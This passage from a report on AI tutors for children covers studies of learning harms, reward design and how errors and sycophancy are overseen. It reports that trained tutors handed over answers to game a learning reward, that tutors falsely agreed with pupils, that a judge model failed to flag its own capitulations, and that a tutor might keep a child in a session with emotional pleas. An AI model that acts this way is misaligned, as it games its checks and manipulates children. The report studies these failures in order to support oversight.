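Pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who used books, but then 17% lower in the exam. Those who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

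The pupils didn't notice this. After each exam, they rated how much they had learned in the session and how well they had done. Pupils who used the plain chatbot gave similar answers on both questions to pupils who used books, although they had learned less. Pupils who used GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than pupils who used books did, but they had not done better. All of them had just worked through a set of problems alone, which should have helped them see what they didn't know.

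A pupil's feeling of progress is a weak signal, probably because it is based on how the practice went. Working through problems with a chatbot feels productive, and nothing during the practice shows a pupil which steps she could have done herself. If a developer had chosen a tutor by asking these pupils how the exam went, the plain chatbot would have looked no worse than a textbook.

In the chat logs, the most common opening message to the plain chatbot was a version of "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered pupils' practice scores, but pupils did no worse on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to solve by a faulty method. Bastani and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from copying, since pupils who had studied the faulty methods would be expected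 to repeat them in the exam.

The copying also shows how little the pupils checked. The tutor's arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its faulty methods did, although these pupils knew arithmetic well enough to catch such errors. Bastani and colleagues can't tell whether the pupils were unable to detect the errors or unwilling to try.

Other signals from the study would have misled a developer in some cases and helped in others. Compared with pupils who had books, pupils with the plain chatbot were willing to give up over two minutes more of their exam time for AI help. That trade makes sense for someone who wants a good mark, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot taught them anything. Pupils spent about 13% longer per session with GPT Tutor than with the plain chatbot, so a developer who rewarded time spent would have picked GPT Tutor, the less harmful program. But the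 same rule would favour a tutor that keeps Maya in a session by telling her it will be sad if she leaves.

The study covered one subject at one school, with pupils older than Maya and a model that made far more mistakes than current ones. A better model would give pupils more right answers to copy, so it might not reduce the harm. But a chatbot doesn't have to do harm, as the gains in the Sierra Leone trial showed. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that they had tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions.

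### Training a tutor on what pupils can do afterwards

A developer could avoid the problem with approval by rewarding the tutor for what pupils can do without it. If a correction clears up the invented child's misconception half the time and agreement never does, she would get 85% of the questions right on a later test with the honest tutor (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 70% with the agreeable one. Her chance of spotting false agreement, s, doesn't affect these scores, so the honest tutor earns the higher reward however trusting she is.

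The test has to measure what students can do without the tutor's help, though. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) reports that an earlier system, TutorRL, trained its tutor with a simulated student. The student had to solve the problem they had just discussed, but it could still see what the tutor had said. The easiest way to raise that score is to give the answer away, and in the paper's tests, the TutorRL tutor did so in 83% of conversations. Bastani's practice scores had a similar flaw, because pupils earned them with the chatbot open.

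Macina and colleagues built a test that is more like Bastani's exam:

1. A small language model plays the student. Before any tutoring, it attempts a test problem 16 times.
2. The tutor helps the student with a different version of that problem, with new numbers or a new story.
3. The researchers hide everything the tutor wrote. The student attempts the test problem 16 more times and can see only its own side of the conversation.
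4. The tutor's reward depends on the share of the possible improvement that the student made. If the student solved the problem 4 times out of 16 before and 10 times out of 16 afterwards, it gained 6 of a possible 12, which gives a score of 0.5.

Measuring the student's starting level in advance also stops the tutor from raising its score by making the student look worse at the beginning.

This test alone did not teach the tutor to stop giving answers away. In an experiment with their smallest model, the tutor trained without further rules handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with them. The student's gains were almost identical (0.23 without the rules and 0.25 with them). Giving away the answer no longer raised the tutor's learning score, but it didn't lower it either.

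Another AI model reads each conversation and applies the rules. It penalizes the tutor for giving away the solution, stating something false, or confirming a student's error. The last penalty targets sycophancy directly, even if no child objects and no test score falls.

Training changed the tutor in ways that nobody had asked for. In the largest version, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves. But the tutor stopped setting independent work, because its reward depended on a single problem and the benefits of independent work would have come later. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of its moves. Simulated students don't get upset and quit, so nothing in training taught the tutor when a child needs encouragement.

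Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated student also lacks a child's working memory and misconceptions. *StudentSim* (2026) tries to narrow this gap with simulated students trained on data from real ones. Experts judged the resulting tutor more accurate and better at guiding pupils than one trained with an ordinary language model playing the student, but their ratings don't establish that pupils learn more from it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers often rate how well AI tutors teach, but much less often measure whether people learn from them. Evidence that the learning lasts or carries over to new problems is especially scarce. So it is still uncertain how much a ten-year-old would gain from a tutor trained to teach a language model.

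### Do children's tutors learn from children?

Whether a tutor learns from children's reactions varies by product, and for many products it isn't public. As the first section described, Google has said that it will not train its models on what under-13s do in Gemini, and OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. OpenAI first built study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students through problems, using written instructions so that the company could learn quickly from "real student feedback". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. That feedback could be anything from interviews to thumbs-up counts, and the students could be adults.

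Many AI companies say they use people's chats for training, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). But when the news site Cybernews reviewed 500 AI companies, it found that 42% didn't mention training on user data in their privacy policies and another 21% were vague about it (Chen, *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character*, 2026). Those figures cover AI companies in general, so they don't show how many children's tutors train on children's reactions.

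Schools can ask for more privacy protection. In September 2026, Microsoft accepted a national teachers' union's rules for data contracts (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). But a school's contract wouldn't normally cover a chatbot that Maya uses at home through her father's account.

Even if a company keeps a promise not to train on children's chats, children's reactions can still shape its tutor. The company could compare two versions of the tutor by how long children use each one, then release the version they use for longer.

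Maya's tutor may also have learned to please people before she used it. Many tutors run on general models, which companies may have trained on ratings from adults. If those ratings taught the model to agree with users, keeping children's data out of later training would protect Maya's privacy but wouldn't remove that tendency.

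## Which design features help children catch a failing tutor?

Even if a developer never trains a tutor on children's reactions, the tutor will sometimes be wrong or too agreeable. Developers can add features that help users notice. The simplest is a line of small print saying that the AI can make mistakes. More ambitious features include displaying the tutor's uncertainty or showing a second answer from another model.

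A design feature can help a child catch more of a tutor's errors in two ways. It can make her better at telling wrong answers from right ones, which raises her sensitivity (d′), or it can make her more willing to object to any answer. For example, a hypothetical pupil might use a tutor that gets 3% of its answers wrong. Her d′ might be 0.5, roughly what pupils achieved with Pepper, the maths robot, on problems they hadn't solved.

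| Over 1,000 answers | Errors she catches (of 30) | Right answers she rejects (of 970) |
|---|---|---|
| With no help | 4 | 49 |
| More suspicious, d′ still 0.5 | 15 | 291 |
| No more suspicious, d′ raised to 2 | 19 | 49 |

If a study counted only the errors a pupil caught, both changes would look like successes. But the suspicious pupil also rejects three in ten of the tutor's correct answers, which are the reason she uses it.

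### Warnings

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested a warning with 270 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a school in Tokyo. The pupils solved pairs of equations with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. The researchers randomly picked twelve pupils in each of seven classes to see a pop-up message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and telling them to think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message that only asked them to read carefully. Eighteen pupils missed the lessons, leaving 252.

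Warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in number of errors or time taken.

Maddox never made a mistake, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance, so the experiment shows that a warning can change what pupils do but not whether it helps them catch errors. Oddly, pupils who had just read that Maddox might be wrong went back to him for more help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the pupils may have doubted his hints and wanted clarification, or that the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. If they doubted themselves, the warning could make things worse for a child like Maya, who needs to blame the tutor when something doesn't fit.

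In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested warnings on a tutor that did make mistakes. In a databases course at a Canadian university, 199 students answered a hard multiple-choice question alone and could then revise their answers with a chatbot running on GPT-4. For some students, every reply ended with a reminder to check it. The chatbot gave poor advice on this question, and students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 when they revised, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 for students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

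Even if that gap is real, the reminders may have made students more suspicious of the chatbot without improving their judgement. When a tutor's advice does more harm than good, a student gains by ignoring all of it. To test whether the reminders improved judgement, researchers would have to include questions on which the chatbot gave good advice and see whether the warned students ignored that too.

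A warning is easy to add, but users may stop noticing it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a survey of 52 mostly young and highly educated people, found disclaimers ineffective, though it did not check whether anyone had read them. After a video warning, more than a third of the children in the Scratch lessons still trusted Gemini to always be correct.

### A tutor that says it isn't sure

In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in a statistics chatbot, tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted its wrong answers less often, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to keep working when they stop relying on the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners with errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources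 more. The learners were adults, as were those in Li's earlier research on flawed AI teaching material, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (2025), so it is uncertain how a ten-year-old would respond to either design.

If a tutor sounds unsure about everything, Maya can't tell which answers to doubt. Suppose it hedged on 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Over 1,000 answers with 30 errors, it would hedge on 18 wrong answers and about 49 right ones. Maya could find more than half of the errors by checking only those 67 answers. This works only if the tutor tends to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. If it is confident in its wrong answers about fractions, it won't hedge on them.

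Children may also prefer a worse tutor because it sounds more confident. Five- and six-year-olds believed a witness who was always confident over one who hesitated when she was wrong. In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), older pupils helped design AI partners for group maths work, and one feature they liked was an AI that is "very confident and explains things like an expert". Pupils might therefore leave a tutor that often hedges for one that doesn't.

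The same pupils, though, gave their top ranking to an AI that spots their errors and suggests they double-check. The researchers recommend that an unsure AI suggest something to do right away, such as verifying a line or drawing a graph. Maya's tutor could say that it might be wrong and ask her whether 4/10 and 9/15 are both more than a half. That would give her a way to settle the doubt, which "I'm not sure" alone doesn't.

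### Practice with errors that children can see

Children who have recently caught a source making mistakes check its next claim more carefully. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) tested this with 122 children aged four to seven.

In the first experiment, 60 children judged statements about animals in an electronic book. Half the children saw only true statements, while the other half also saw a few absurd ones, such as "zebras have red and green stripes" next to a picture of an ordinary zebra. All the children then read that aliens called zorpies always have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses, and children could tap any number of them to reveal their eyes before deciding whether the claim was true.

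Children who had seen only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average, while those who had seen some false ones checked 6.63. Some checked all 20. In the second experiment, the share of false statements ranged from 0% to 80%, and children checked more zorpies when more of the statements had been false. The older children, especially the seven-year-olds, adjusted their checking the most.

All but 7 of the 122 children eventually accepted the claim about zorpies, which was true. This is the most encouraging part of the result, because the children's suspicion mostly led them to look for evidence instead of rejecting the claim. But because the claim was true, the experiment didn't test whether they would catch a false one. Orticio and colleagues simulated that, using the numbers of zorpies the children had checked. To illustrate, if 2 of the 20 zorpies had broken the rule, a child who checked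 two would have had a 19% chance of finding an exception, and a child who checked seven a 59% chance.

Checking was unusually easy here because one tap gave a clear answer and the screen showed all the evidence. The earlier errors were blatant, and Orticio and colleagues expect no such effect from errors children can't detect. They also can't say how far the children's doubt spread, since a child might have come to distrust the book, the tablet or the experimenter. The test came right after the false statements, so we don't know whether the extra care would have lasted until the next day.

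Research on adults gives a reason for caution. "Inoculation" programmes show people weak or refuted forms of misinformation to help them resist it later. Orticio and colleagues cite an analysis which found that these programmes made people more inclined to call things false, but no better at telling true from false. They also cite work in which adults who had adapted to a mostly false news feed were more likely to reject true headlines.

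### Should a tutor make mistakes on purpose?

If children grow careless when a source is always right, a developer could plant an occasional error to keep them alert. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) did this with 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. When an AI model wrote code that passed all the tests, the software had the model add a realistic bug before the student saw it. Students were told at the start of the course that the code was likely to contain mistakes and that they should read it carefully, but the screen didn't show which bugs were deliberate.

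Students more often repaired bugs by editing the code directly when the bugs were planted than when they arose from the students' own prompts, and their next attempt succeeded more often. Some said they had become more careful about checking. But automatic tests showed when the code failed, so students practised finding and fixing a fault they already knew was there, whereas a pupil doing homework has to suspect the fault first.

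Planted errors can also do more harm than the real errors they train children to find. The tutor in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* made about 1.4 factual errors per 1,000 drafted messages. If a developer planted an error in one of every 50 messages, a pupil would meet 20 per 1,000. Pupils who had solved a problem themselves missed 19% of Pepper's wrong answers. A pupil who did as well would miss about four of the planted errors, nearly three times the total number of real errors, and pupils who knew less would miss more.

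Whether pupils know to expect errors makes a difference. In the workshop where children built their own chatbots, Ozturk and colleagues used software that inserted fluent wrong answers without any sign on the screen, and pupils could not switch it off. The setting applied to the whole course, and pupils did the same activities whether or not they had consent to take part in the research. One argument for the secrecy is that a pupil who knows about a test may be more alert than usual, so hidden errors give a truer picture of how she behaves at home. The risk was also modest, because the workshop taught pupils about AI errors and they were testing chatbots, not relying on them to learn fractions.

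A homework tutor has a weaker case for inserting hidden errors. Maya comes to it for correct answers, and she can't agree to an exercise she doesn't know about. If she found out later, she might conclude the tutor had tricked her and stop trusting it. Hidden errors can also teach the wrong lesson. The workshop software stopped inserting them once a pupil had written clear enough instructions for her chatbot, so a child could easily think AI errors are the user's fault.

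Planted errors can provide most of their benefit without being secret. A tutor could announce a game in which one of the next five explanations is wrong, use only topics the pupil has already mastered, and reveal the error at the end whether or not she found it. She would still have to work out which explanation was false. The game would measure her everyday vigilance less well than hidden errors would. A developer who wants that measurement can hide the errors after asking her and her parents for permission, and correct every one before she closes the program.

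### Answering before the tutor does

Pupils who had already solved a problem were far better at judging Pepper's answer because they knew how to solve it. This does not show that every tutor should make pupils answer first, since a pupil who writes down a wrong answer has only that to compare with the tutor's.

The students in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* all answered before consulting the chatbot, and their marks still fell once they consulted it. Answering first may help learning more than oversight. Bo and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's explanations helped people learn, especially if they had tried the problems first.

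Answering first also carries a risk if the tutor can see the answer, because a sycophantic tutor may then agree with it. *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2023) found that having a model refine people's own solutions increased their trust in it. A safer design would let Maya type her answer into a box that the model can't read, and show both answers side by side only after the tutor has answered. She would then know that the tutor hadn't copied her. Nobody seems to have tested this with children, and it would slow them down. Some would surely type any number just to see the tutor's answer.

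### A second answer, or something to check

When a newcomer offered an answer, preschoolers believed her over an informant who had been inaccurate, but they didn't ask the newcomer for one. This suggests that a tutor should show a second answer on the screen without waiting for the child to request it. According to Stevens News, adults rarely reported the errors in Li's statistics chatbot, even though they had access to a textbook and a search engine.

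The second answer could come from another AI model. If both models got 3% of questions wrong and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 58 of 1,000 questions, including nearly all of the tutor's 30 errors. If the second model repeated half of the tutor's errors, the two would disagree on only about 30 questions and expose 15 of the tutor's errors. Models trained on similar text may well make the same errors, and Maya would take their agreement as proof that the answer was right.

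Ozturk and colleagues built software with two tools for checking a chatbot's answers. One sends a reply to a separate model for fact-checking, and the other shows two models' answers side by side. When the models disagree, a child still has to decide which one is right. She might pick the friendlier or more confident answer, but she might also take both to a parent, which she would have had no reason to do with only one answer. The study examined how children design chatbots, not whether these tools help them catch errors.

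A child can also check an answer against something she can see. Most four-year-olds believe what they see over what an informant tells them, and the children who checked zorpies needed only a tap to see the evidence. Students in the databases course asked for citations to the textbook or to their own course material, but a link to a whole chapter would probably not help Maya much, because she would have to open it and find the right passage. A button that drew 4/10 and 9/15 as two shaded bars would show her at once that the shaded parts are different lengths. Ordinary graphics software has to draw the bars, though, because the tutor could get the drawing wrong too.

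No experiment with children and AI tutors seems to have compared answers with and without such a check. The check would work well for fractions and code, but much less well for essays. A child who sees a row of links may also trust the answer more without opening any of them.

### A plainer tutor and fewer apologies

Preschoolers can be less forgiving of a machine's errors than of a person's, so children might be less likely to excuse a failing tutor if it has no name, face or feelings. The evidence from older learners is less promising. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students worked with one tutor they believed was human and another they believed was an AI. They thought less of a tutor when they noticed it making a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away, and the researchers saw no consistent difference in how students reacted to the two. One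 student whose AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer called the mistake "expected" and supposed that AI just doesn't remember much.

Making a tutor less humanlike also has a drawback. Most of the children in the Scratch lessons found Gemini's voice friendly and patient, and a child who likes a tutor may practise for longer. A developer could keep the tutor's patient manner but remove its claims to feel sad or proud, which add nothing to an explanation.

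Apologies can lead students to excuse a tutor's mistakes too easily. The computer science students were especially likely to play down a mistake if the tutor had acknowledged and corrected it. In Flanagan's game, six- and seven-year-olds forgave an apologetic robot more readily than an apologetic woman. Some of this forgiveness is sensible when the tutor has really corrected its mistake, since an apology alone does not repair the damage.

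A better correction would tell Maya that the tutor's rule about subtracting from the top and bottom was wrong, list the questions on which she had used it, and offer to go through them again. Even five-year-olds can rethink what an unreliable informant told them earlier, so a ten-year-old should be able to use this kind of correction. However, the tutor can only correct errors that somebody has found.

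### Lessons about AI

Lessons can change what children believe about AI. Ozturk and colleagues found that middle- and high-school pupils rated their own awareness of AI errors higher after a workshop. They also describe work by Druga and Ko, in which children who trained their own machine-learning models became more sceptical of what devices can do and gave more of the credit or blame to the programmers. Thinking about the programmers could help children recognise manipulation, since a child has to know that people made the tutor before she can ask what they want.

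It is harder to show that lessons change what people do. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene gave 60 adults, whose average age was 50, puzzles that involved ranking items by their usefulness for survival. Each person ranked the items, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then made a final one. They did two puzzles before a lesson and two after it. Everyone watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other 32 learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt or asking for criticism and evidence.

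The extra training made the chatbot slightly less likely to put people's wrong items in exactly the same places as they had. But it repeated those items about as often as before, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Even the improvement is uncertain, because the chatbot had initially mirrored the people who got the extra training more, so its mirroring had more room to fall.

Since both groups learned about sycophancy, the experiment can't show what a basic lesson does compared with none. But neither group's final rankings improved significantly after the lessons. Participants were also trying to change the chatbot's behaviour through their prompts, which is a different skill from noticing that it has agreed too easily. A ten-year-old would probably find both harder, though she might get far more practice at school than one short video provides.

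### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A feature can raise sensitivity only if something about it differs between right and wrong answers. The small print under a chat window is the same either way. When the tutor says two fractions are equal, the two shaded bars match if it is right and don't match if it is wrong. The table sorts the features by whether they differ in this way, and most of the entries are predictions.

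| Feature | Likely effect on a child | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | More suspicion | Ages 12–13, with a tutor that made no errors |
| Doubt in every reply | More suspicion | Adults with a chatbot |
| Doubt only where errors are likely | Higher sensitivity | Ages 5–6 with people, who preferred constant confidence |
| Shorter replies | Perhaps higher sensitivity to errors of logic | Adults with a chatbot |
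| Practice with visible errors | More suspicion, which leads to checking | Ages 4–7, with no tutor |
| Answering first, out of the tutor's sight | Higher sensitivity if she can solve the problem | Ages 7–11 with a robot, but not as a test of this feature |
| A second answer, shown unasked | Higher sensitivity if the sources err separately | Ages 3–4 with people |
| Something she can check at once | Higher sensitivity | Ages 4–7, with no tutor |
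| Plainer tutor, fewer apologies | Less forgiveness after errors she notices | Ages 3–7 with robots |
| Lessons about AI | More knowledge and some suspicion | Adults with a chatbot |

A child's suspicion is still useful when she can check answers quickly and easily. The suspicious pupil at the start of this section objected to 306 answers out of 1,000, of which 15 were wrong. If she could check each one in ten seconds by tapping a button, she would find those 15 errors in 51 minutes without rejecting any right answers. If each check took two minutes because she had to go downstairs and ask her father, she would need over ten hours and would give up long before finishing.

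## Who can check the tutor when the child cannot?

Maya's father could check one doubtful fraction for her, but not the 306 answers that a suspicious pupil might bring him. So most of the checking has to happen when neither of them is looking at the screen, either before children use the tutor or afterwards, by reviewing its past conversations.

Teachers, parents, the developer, independent testers and regulators can provide such external oversight. Each sees a different part of what goes on.

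| Overseer | What they can see | What they can judge | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Classwork and marks, and conversations if the school's product stores them | The subject, and what this pupil usually gets wrong | Lessons, tasks and whether the class uses the tutor |
| Parent | The child at home, and sometimes the chat history | The child's mood and habits, and the subject if they remember it | When and whether the child uses the tutor |
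| Developer | Stored conversations from all its users | Patterns across many users, though it may profit from heavy use | The tutor itself |
| Independent tester | Replies to its own test questions | Whether the tutor meets a fixed standard | Nothing directly, but it can publish what it finds |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whether a company has broken a rule | The company's conduct, through orders and fines |

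Nobody listed in the table sees all of Maya's mistake. Her teacher will see the 4 but not the tutor's explanation that led to it. The developer may have the explanation on a server but doesn't know that she handed in the 4.

### Do teachers and parents read the conversations?

Expert tutors can check an AI tutor when that is their job. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a British trial in which tutors read every message before a pupil did and changed 926 of the 3,617 drafts. Pacing accounted for 44% of the edits and tone for another 20%. One tutor said she overrode the model because pupils often got frustrated by its questions and lost interest.

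The trial is weaker evidence of how well supervising tutors notice errors, because its count of five left out the 2,691 drafts they approved without an edit, so it could not include errors they missed on first reading. Supervisors may also become less careful over time, as children do with a source that is usually right. The tutors grew more comfortable with AI during the trial, and most said its most useful feature was that they could support several pupils at once. Nobody measured whether they read less carefully by the end.

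An ordinary teacher has far more to read and no time set aside for it. In the Sierra Leone trial described earlier, pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, according to *Teaching with Gemini*. About 24 classes used it for roughly eight weeks, or about 590 messages per class per week. At ten seconds a message, reading one class's conversations would take a teacher over an hour and a half each week, and reading five classes' would take about eight hours. Those pupils shared devices and used Gemini in only half of their maths lessons.

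A teacher who read everything might not learn much about the pupils either. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on middle schools in Tennessee where pupils practised maths with Khanmigo. Only 14.5% of the pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A teacher could spot a false rule in such a conversation, but couldn't tell from a reply of "ok" whether the pupil had believed it.

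Teachers do better with material they check once for a whole class, because an hour spent on a worksheet improves it for every pupil who gets it, while an hour spent on Maya's conversation helps only her. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes seven maths teachers, with 521 pupils between them, who used ChatGPT to rewrite problems around pupils' interests. For a lesson on circles, it suggested Minecraft, a game in which nearly everything is made of square blocks. The teachers spent extra time adapting what it gave them.

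There is even less evidence about parents. Nobody seems to have measured how often they read a child's conversations with a tutor, or how many errors they catch when they do. The Pew survey cited at the start of this report suggests that many parents don't know these conversations exist. A parent who has forgotten how fractions work is also a novice, and the adult novices who learned statistics from a faulty chatbot reported only about 15% of its errors.

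Parents are better placed to notice manipulation. Maya's father can see, without knowing any maths, that she finished her worksheet at seven and is still talking to the tutor at nine. He can ask why and turn the tutor off.

### Tests before release

A developer or an outside tester can look for failures before any child encounters them. For example, a tester could have a program play a pupil who says that A is 4 in A/10 = 9/15 and insists on it when the tutor corrects her. The tester knows the right answer and the misconception in advance, so scoring the reply is fairly easy. Since a language model can reply differently each time, the tester repeats the conversation many times and records how often the tutor fails. The tester can then run the same test on the next version to see whether it is better or worse.

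Tests of this kind don't use children's data and can cover thousands of problems. But they only find failures that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its ChatGPT update because it hadn't tested for it. A developer can also tune a tutor to a published test, so an independent tester should keep some questions secret.

An AI tutor's certification also goes out of date quickly. The pupils in Sierra Leone began the trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished it with Gemini 3.0 Pro, because Google released an update on 18 November 2025, about six weeks in, and the research team had chosen to let classes use the current version. Certifying the first model would have provided little evidence about the second.

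### Automated judges and human samples

Once children are using a tutor, a second AI model can read the conversations and flag suspicious ones, but it will miss some failures and flag some sound exchanges. Suppose a tutor has 100,000 exchanges with pupils and fails in 1,000 of them. If the second model flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the sound exchanges, it will flag 800 failures and 4,950 sound exchanges. A person who reads 100 flagged exchanges will find about 14 failures, compared with about one in 100 exchanges picked at random.

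The judge also passes 200 failures, which people will miss if they read only the exchanges it flagged. This matters most for sycophancy, because when GPT-5.2 acted as a judge in the EduFrameTrap tests, it flagged none of the replies in which it had itself given in. People therefore need to read a random sample of all exchanges, including those the judge passed.

If a failure occurs in 1% of exchanges, an auditor needs a random sample of at least 299 exchanges to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When a failure occurs in a share p of exchanges, the chance that n random exchanges contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

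That assumes the auditor recognises every failure she reads. If she recognises only a share r of them, p falls to p × r and she needs a larger sample.

| How often the tutor fails | Auditor recognises every failure | Recognises half | Recognises 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of exchanges | 59 | 119 | 398 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,996 |
| 0.14% | 2,139 | 4,279 | 14,264 |

The last column uses the rate at which adult novices reported a chatbot's errors, so an auditor who doesn't know the subject may have to read several times as much as one who does. A maths teacher would notice the error in Maya's fraction, but someone hired to check for rude language might read that you must do the same to the top and bottom, remember hearing it at school, and accept it.

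A sample with no failures also can't rule out many failures in wider use. If an expert reads 299 exchanges and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but a tutor that answers a million questions a week could still fail nearly 10,000 times each week. If she finds exactly one failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.01% to almost 1.9%.

Failures may also cluster among certain children. Suppose a tutor wrongly agrees in half of its exchanges with the most trusting 2% of children and never does so with the rest, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues singled out its susceptible users. The overall rate is 1%, so a random sample still needs 299 exchanges. But an auditor who knew which children were most trusting would need only five of their exchanges for a 97% chance of seeing the problem. Test accounts that pose as unsure or lonely pupils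 can reveal the same problem without anyone sorting real children.

An auditor can't detect some failures from a single exchange. She can't tell whether praise is excessive without reading the essay it refers to, and she might need to read two weeks of one child's conversations to see that the tutor always gives a reason for one more exercise at bedtime.

### Monitoring the tutor means reading the child

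A transcript that shows a tutor's mistakes also records what the child said. It may show that she can't do fractions at ten, and perhaps more personal things, since half of the Australian children who used an AI assistant had used it for something personal or social. A pupil who knows that her teacher reads everything may stop asking questions she finds embarrassing, which are some of the best questions to ask a machine.

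Auditors can reduce the intrusion on children's privacy. In Sierra Leone the research team recorded every conversation, with parents' consent and the pupils' agreement, and used software to remove personal details before analysis. Even with names removed, a child can still identify herself by describing her family or her school.

Sampling protects most pupils' privacy. If 100,000 pupils use a tutor, reading every conversation exposes all of them, while an audit of 299 random exchanges exposes at most 299 pupils, or 0.3%, and only a few lines from each. An auditor could also read only the tutor's replies, which would catch many factual errors and most pleas for the child to stay. This would miss sycophancy, because the auditor cannot tell that the tutor has given in to a pupil without seeing what the pupil said.

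If a company deletes conversations the same day, it protects children from leaks and nosy adults, but an investigator who hears about a fault a month later has nothing to examine. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small random sample of conversations for a few months, separate from training data, and to tell children and parents about it in words they understand.

### Checking the tutor by what pupils learn

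A learning trial avoids most of this reading. Researchers randomly assign some classes to use the tutor and others to carry on without it, then give everyone the same test with no tutor available. The child doesn't have to notice a problem. If a tutor teaches her to subtract the same number from the top and bottom of a fraction, her marks will suffer even if she adores the tutor and trusts every word. Asking her how it went would not work as well, since pupils can misjudge their own performance, as the Turkish pupils did with their exams.

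Good trials were scarce until recently. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) searched a collection of over 800 papers as of October 2025. It found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect, and no high-quality studies of pupils in American schools. Three larger trials have come out since, with very different results.

| | Sierra Leone (June 2026) | Tennessee (August 2026) | University of Maryland (October 2026) |
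|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | Pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths, in 18 schools | Students of 30 professors |
| Tutor | Gemini, in lessons led by teachers | Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions | An assistant developed at the university |
| Length | About eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Compared with | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | The same courses without the assistant |
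| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 in final grades |

Ghahramani (2026) announced the first result for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Google helped run the trial of its own product, which is a reason for caution, but it registered its plans in advance and paid an outside firm to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. It also measures the combined effect of prepared lessons, work in pairs, class discussion and Gemini, so it doesn't show how much Gemini contributed.

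In Tennessee, pupils gained about as much as earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises without any AI. Nearly all of them tried the AI tutor, Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Such light use couldn't have done much good or harm, so the trial is weak evidence about the quality of Khanmigo's explanations. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem among younger children. Nearly half of the elementary pupils left to use an AI reading tutor by themselves never opened it, even though they had session time set aside.

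The Maryland trial is the clearest case of a trial used as oversight. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university wanted to give the assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and the provost asked Jing Liu to study it first. Liu randomly chose 15 of the 30 professors to add it to their courses. Students' engagement and grades both suffered. The figure in the table comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, and compares sections of the same course. The students were adults, and grades reflect effort and attendance as well as knowledge, so a ten-year-old would not necessarily lose as much. But the result came before the university had rolled the assistant out to everyone, when a check is most useful.

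*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that other university students gained 0.26 standard deviations per class with AI that their own instructors had designed. None of these trials compared the same tutor with and without a teacher in charge, so none directly tested whether a tutor helps when a teacher decides how to use it. That explanation would be consistent with both this result and the one from Sierra Leone.

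### Accurate and still not very good

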